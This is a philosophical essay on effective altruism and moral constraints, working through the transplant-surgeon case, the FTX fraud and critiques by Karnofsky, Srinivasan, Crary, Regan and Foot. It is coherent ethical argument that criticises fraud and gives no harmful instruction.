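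Under the act consequentialist formula, the surgeon must kill the man if nothing else differs. One person dies if he does, and five die if he sends the man home, so killing has the highest V.

Ross gave an example about promises. Suppose Nadia could do 1,000 units of good for one person by keeping a promise to him, or 1,001 for someone else by breaking it. The formula requires her to break it, but Ross thought she should clearly keep it. He thought a promise has some weight of its own but isn't absolute, since a person may miss an appointment to help the victims of an accident. If that weight were 200 units, Nadia should still keep her word when breaking it would do 1,150 units of good, but not when it would do 1,300. A constraint against killing could work in the same way with far more weight, so that the surgeon may not kill one person to save five, but perhaps somebody may kill one to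 save a million.

### How consequentialists reply

One reply is that killing the man wouldn't have the best results. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the transplants save all five patients. The expected gain is then 5 × 0.9 − 1 = 3.5 lives. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that the truth comes out, and 1,000 people would then die because they were afraid to go to hospital, the expected loss is 10 lives, so the surgeon should send the man home.

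This gives the right answer, but uncomfortably, the answer depends on the risk that the murder will be discovered. If the surgeon hid the murder well enough to cut that risk to one in a thousand, the expected loss would fall to one life and killing the man would become his duty. Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, accepted that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, though he knew that most people reject this.

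Another reply is that surgeons should follow a firm rule against killing patients, because they are bad at recognising exceptions. Suppose a hundred surgeons each become convinced that they have found an exception, and only ten are right. If they all acted, those ten would save a net forty lives, but the other ninety would kill ninety people for nothing, so following the rule would save fifty more lives. This is Railton's distinction between a test of right action and a method of making decisions, and it explains why no real surgeon should even consider killing a patient to save others. But the act consequentialist still has to say that the ten would have acted rightly by killing. She also has to explain the other ninety murders as mistaken estimates, when what is obviously wrong with them is what the surgeons did to their patients. Hooker can avoid this by letting the best rules determine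 which acts are right, but he then gives up the strong claim.

Some consequentialists accept that killing the man would be right in the imaginary case. They say our horror comes from real life, where nobody can be so sure of the results, and that it misleads us when a philosopher removes the uncertainty. This reply is consistent and may explain part of the reaction, but it doesn't explain why people who fully accept the stipulations still think the man has a claim not to be used in this way. Consequentialists who give this reply also can't rely heavily on reactions to other invented cases, such as the drowning child.

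Effective altruists don't have to choose among these replies. *Effective Justice* (Crisp and Pummer 2020) leaves room for constraints in the movement's central recommendation, as Pummer and MacAskill did in their definition. It bases that recommendation on modest reasons to help others that Ross could have accepted. But an effective altruist who believes there are constraints believes we have obligations other than doing good.

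### Maximising with other people's money

The fraud at FTX is the best-known case of someone close to effective altruism treating such duties as negotiable. Sam Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to earn money to give away, and he argued that donors should take much bigger risks than other people. A second million dollars matters less than the first to someone who spends it on himself, so he has reason to be cautious, but a donor can do nearly as much good with each extra million.

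In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so a person who cares only about expected value should keep playing. After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840.

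Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, told the jury at his 2023 trial that he called himself a utilitarian. She said he thought that utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing didn't work, and that the only moral rule that mattered was to do whatever would maximise utility. This is very close to the claim that our only moral obligation is to do the most good.

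*U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, sets out the evidence. Bankman-Fried told customers that FTX kept their money safe, while he moved billions of dollars of it to Alameda. He and a co-founder had written "special privileges" into the exchange's code that gave Alameda a $65 billion line of credit. The money went toward Alameda's debts, investments, political donations and property. Ellison testified that working for him had made her more willing to "lie and steal". When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November 2022, FTX couldn't pay them. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that the trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy,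 and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

He has spent 2026 trying to undo his conviction. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused him a new trial in April, and that the appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon. In September he took his case to the Supreme Court, according to CNN news relayed in Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026).

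On appeal he argued that his investments were sound, that many of them had since become profitable or would have done, and that customers would have got their money back. The court held that none of this mattered, because he had defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money, however strongly he believed that he could return it. The law here works like a constraint. On the strong claim, by contrast, the likely returns would have been the right thing to look at.

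### Was the philosophy to blame?

Defenders of maximising can say that Bankman-Fried maximised badly. A careful estimate would have included the chance of a run on the exchange, customers' lost savings, and the damage to every cause he supported. They would be right, and these risks would have given an intelligent utilitarian strong reasons to leave the deposits alone.

But the case against him depends heavily on those wider effects. Effective altruists often assume that a dollar does about 100 times as much good for someone very poor as for someone well off. If all the customers were well off and nothing else followed, their loss of $8 billion would matter no more than an $80 million gain for the very poor. The calculation counts against stealing only if it includes lost trust, ruined lives and the risk of getting caught, and the person doing it was the one who wanted the money.

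It is also unclear how far effective altruism influenced Sam Bankman-Fried. People have long committed fraud without a philosophy to justify it, and much of the money went on luxury property and celebrity deals. After FTX collapsed, he agreed in messages to a journalist that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, though he later said he had meant something narrower. The movement's leading philosophers had already written that effective altruism does not permit people to violate moral constraints for the greater good. Most likely, he used the philosophy as a ready excuse and ignored the parts that would have stopped him. A firm belief that he owed customers their money, whatever good he could do with it, would have been a much better safeguard than a more careful calculation of the consequences.

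Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, warned about this in September 2022, about two months before FTX failed. Gabriel quotes an earlier statement of his that effective altruism "insists on the maximization of good accomplished", but by then he had changed his mind. *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky 2022) argues that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea for anyone who isn't sure that she has the right goal. Effective altruists aren't sure, since some think that the more people there are in the far future the better, while others think nearly the opposite.

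Karnofsky thinks it unclear whether utilitarianism even favours honesty and keeping promises. If 80 per cent of the movement's utilitarians thought it did and 20 per cent thought it didn't, the minority would be enough to make the community unusually dishonest, and would also reduce the benefits of honesty for everyone else. He thought most members behaved with integrity, but more in spite of utilitarianism than because of it.

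The natural answer is that people should maximise *correctly*, since being trustworthy usually does the most good in the long run. Karnofsky mostly agrees, but doubts that anyone can make the case convincingly enough to keep the whole community honest. He points out that a good goal can still do harm when many people adopt it. One reader replied that members feel more pressure to fit in and live a normal life than to maximise. That may well be true of most members, but a few people with a great deal of money can do enormous damage. After the collapse, Karnofsky wrote that he would now be less reassuring about how well the movement avoids this danger.

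His warning gives even a convinced maximiser reason to act as if constraints were real, but it doesn't show that they are. Karnofsky goes a little further, saying he thinks honesty is good in itself and that he would have trouble accepting an argument for dishonesty even if the reasoning seemed sound.

### Injustice and its causes

Suppose Nadia owns shares in a mining company that has poisoned a village's river. She could put $4,000 towards cleaning it up, or do more good by spending the money on malaria medicine in another country. The villagers might say that she owes them the money. On the strong claim, they are just some of the many people she could help, and she could help others more.

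Many critics on the left think that effective altruists make this mistake about poverty in general. Srinivasan complains that MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* uses the word "oppression" only once and doesn't discuss the deeper sources of misery, such as debt, imperialism, war and the exploitation of labour. The movement, she writes, "leaves everything just as it is". Crary argues in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) that effective altruism owes its success mainly to how well it suits the institutions that cause some of the harms it tries to relieve. Crary's main example is animal advocacy, where groups that rate charities have steered money away from organisations they judge ineffective and pressed others to change their work to suit the ratings.

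Gabriel gives two examples of what a count of wellbeing leaves out. In the first, a donor can split her money equally between two villages in different countries, or spend it all on one of them and do very slightly more good. The villages have never heard of each other, so nobody will feel resentful. Gabriel thinks there is still a reason to split the money, because it is unfair for one village to get everything. In the second, a country's dangerous factories have lifted many people out of poverty and killed some of their workers. A campaign for safety laws would save workers' lives but leave fewer jobs. Gabriel expects most effective altruists to refuse to fund it even if they had nothing else to spend the money on. He suggests that they check whether the programmes they recommend seriously harm anyone.

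Berkey answered the complaint about institutions in a 2018 article, arguing that because effective altruists want to do the most good, they are already committed to political reform wherever it would do more good than charity. A critic who would still choose reform when it does less good has to justify that choice to the people who go without help. Chappell argues that if the critics' evidence suggests reform is the better bet, effective altruists should support it, and if it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for thinking reform is better.

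Srinivasan accepts that effective altruism could in principle support an anti-capitalist revolution, or count justice and dignity as part of the good, but she doubts that its methods would be any use in such cases. MacAskill once estimated that an Oxford student's decision to go into politics had an expected value of £8 million. Srinivasan asks how anyone could make the same calculation for a revolution that would change what people are like. Chappell replies that someone with no idea whether a revolution would make things better has little reason to start one, especially when they could save a life with the same effort. That seems right, but it doesn't refute Srinivasan's narrower point that effective altruists have to rely on political judgement for such questions, like everyone else.

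The dilemma works less well against critics who think that justice gives people claims of their own. On their view, the villagers by the river have a claim on Nadia that doesn't depend on what her best bet is. Chappell allows for this by suggesting that people might first meet their special obligations, including any duty to resist injustice at home, and then do as much good as they can. He adds that it may be unjust to neglect the far worse plight of the global poor. Both suggestions are sensible, but accepting the first means giving up the claim that doing the most good is our only moral obligation.

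Two articles from autumn 2026 make a different complaint. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) raises no major objection to the movement's founding principles. It reports that Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest grantmaker, made about $840 million of grants in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly from AI, and about $150 million to global health and development. It argues that much of the AI money supports a privileged circle of researchers and activists, and that AI safety is hardly a neglected cause now that investors value Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion. The last point is weak, since investing in a company that builds AI isn't the same as funding work to make AI safe. But if the grants do little good, effective altruists have reason by their own standards to stop making them.

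In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic), Gyauch-Lewis (2026) writes that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it gave them a justification for the oligarchy they wanted to build. This is a reason to expect that a movement with such donors will be slow to examine how they got their money, but it is not evidence that the movement's central idea is false, because people can adopt a sound idea for bad reasons.

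### Promoting justice effectively

Crisp and Pummer suggest that people who care about justice could borrow the method. They argue that we have a reason to promote justice for everyone, and more reason to promote more of it. Suppose a campaigner could spend $100,000 either freeing two wrongly imprisoned people or changing a police practice that would otherwise put twenty innocent people in prison. If everything else is equal, she should change the practice. Someone who ignores the difference because both causes are worthy makes the same mistake as a donor who saves one child when the same money could save three.

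Their own cases show how widely the idea applies. If you must break your promises either to two people or to ten, and the promises to the ten are more serious, you should break your promises to the two, even if the total benefit is the same either way. If you can stop someone else from committing either a few small injustices or many large ones, you should stop the large ones. You should also help the billion worst-off people rather than give an equal benefit to a billion people who include many of the best-off.

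"Effective justice" is a good answer to the suspicion that only a narrow view of wellbeing can support comparing charities. If injustice is bad, a consequentialist can also count it in V along with suffering, and the strong claim will then take account of justice too. But this doesn't bring back constraints. If the surgeon could prevent five murders by murdering one man, a rule to minimise injustice would require him to do it, because there would then be less injustice in the world.

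Scheffler, who defended the prerogative, finds constraints puzzling. If murder is so terrible, why may nobody commit one to prevent five? The usual answer is that each person has a claim against everyone else not to be killed. The one man has this claim against the surgeon, and the other five have it against the people who are about to murder them. The surgeon must respect the claim against him, which he can't do by violating it to protect claims against others. Crisp and Pummer leave room for this, suggesting that a person may have a strict duty not to steal purses without having an equally strict duty to stop other people from stealing them.

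### When everyone does the best she can

Another worry about institutions is that effective altruists think too much about what each person can do alone. Suppose Nadia and Sophie are on a beach. Four children are in trouble near the shore, and each woman can swim out and save two of them. Ten others are clinging to a rock, and saving them takes two people to row a boat. There is no time to save both groups. The table shows how many children live.

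| | Sophie swims | Sophie goes to the boat |
|---|---|---|
| **Nadia swims** | 4 | 2 |
| **Nadia goes to the boat** | 2 | 10 |

If both women swim, four children live. Neither can save more by changing only her own choice, because if Nadia goes to the boat while Sophie swims, only two live. Each therefore meets the act consequentialist test by doing the most good she can given what the other does, even though together they let ten children drown to save four.

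The philosopher Donald Regan analysed such cases in 1980, and Alexander Dietz used similar reasoning against effective altruism in 2019. Buying bed nets is like swimming, because each donor can save somebody whatever other people do. Starting a political movement is more like using the boat, because one person's effort may achieve nothing unless many others join in. So if every donor asks only what her own next $4,000 will do, they may all buy nets and never start the movement. Dietz concludes that effective altruists should recognise obligations that people have as a group.

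In this case everybody agrees that saving ten children is better than saving four, whereas the case of Uhuru's watch depended on a disputed way of weighing small harms to many people against large harms to one.

A consequentialist can reply that Nadia could also shout to Sophie. Even if she can't, she should go to the boat if she thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that Sophie will. If p is the probability that Sophie goes to the boat, an average of 10p + 2(1 − p) children are saved if Nadia goes there too and 2p + 4(1 − p) if she swims, and the two are equal when p is 0.2. Chappell finds it bizarre to think that effective altruists oppose coordination. If there were compelling evidence that one large grant for systemic change would do more good than anything small donors could achieve separately, he expects that the big funders would pay for it and that members would organise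 the small donors to join in.

That answers the complaint about the movement's practice, at least where somebody can organise the others. But when nobody can do that, it is possible for everyone to satisfy the formula while the group does far worse than it could have. Regan's solution requires each person to be ready to cooperate with whoever else is willing, in whatever would then do the most good. This duty adds something to act consequentialism, but its aim is still to do good. The beach example therefore supports changing how consequentialists state their view much more than it supports promises, rights or constraints.

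### Is there such a thing as "the most good"?

These objections all allow for a best outcome, but add other moral considerations. Foot thought this conceded too much. In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985), she asks why consequentialism remains compelling even to people who are sure that the surgeon must not kill. She answers that they accept the seemingly undeniable idea that it can never be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. They then have to explain how the surgeon could be right to refuse to kill, when refusing seems to mean choosing a worse world.

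Foot replies that "a better state of affairs" may not mean anything when it is said from nobody's point of view in particular. People often call an event good from their own point of view. When a team scores in the last minute, half the crowd thinks it is good and half doesn't, and it would be silly to ask which half is right from a neutral point of view. Moral talk is different, because a kind person wants other people's lives to go well whoever they are. If she can save either one stranger or five, she has a clear reason to call saving five the better result.

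But kindness, or benevolence, is only one of the virtues. Justice, another virtue, limits what a person may do out of kindness. In the surgeon's case justice forbids the killing, so benevolence can't require it. On Foot's view, the claim that the world with the murder is better only makes sense as a claim about what benevolence requires, so the surgeon who refuses hasn't chosen the worse outcome. Good results matter within morality as the aim of one virtue, and there is no sum of good outside morality that all the virtues serve.

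Crary, who draws on Foot and other critics of consequentialism, makes a similar argument against effective altruism. Crary holds that talk of doing the "most good" is confused, and that charity ratings that depend on it have no authority, even if the people who produce them aren't consequentialists.

Crisp and Pummer give the best reply in a footnote. When effective altruists talk about doing good, they mean benefiting others, and someone who doubts that anything is good from the point of view of the universe can still accept that some acts benefit people more than others. A charity that keeps three children alive benefits people more than a charity that keeps only one alive, if the children are otherwise alike. On Foot's own view, a kind person has good reason to prefer the first. GiveWell's figures may be wrong in many ways, but they don't depend on the idea that Foot rejects, so Crary's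 conclusion about charity ratings doesn't follow from Foot's argument.

Utilitarians could try to save the strong claim in the same way. They define V as the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so they could drop the word "good" and say that our only obligation is to make that sum as large as possible. The sum makes sense to anyone who thinks that we can compare one person's gain with another's loss. But the claim would no longer seem obvious. "Never choose the worse outcome" sounds like common sense, but the surgeon's case makes people doubt that we should always choose the larger total of benefits, whatever we have to do to people to get it.

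A consequentialist can still resist Foot's premise. An earthquake that kills five people seems worse than one that kills one, even to somebody who will never meet the victims. If you hear that a stranger in another city died in an accident and his organs saved five people, you will probably think this better news than if he had lived and the five had died. If so, most of us can rank outcomes impartially, and it would be odd if the ranking became meaningless when the death was a murder. Foot could answer that only benevolence is involved when nobody acts unjustly, but it seems simpler to grant the consequentialist the ranking. The surgeon would still have no right to kill the man, even if he agreed that the outcome would be better if the man happened to die.
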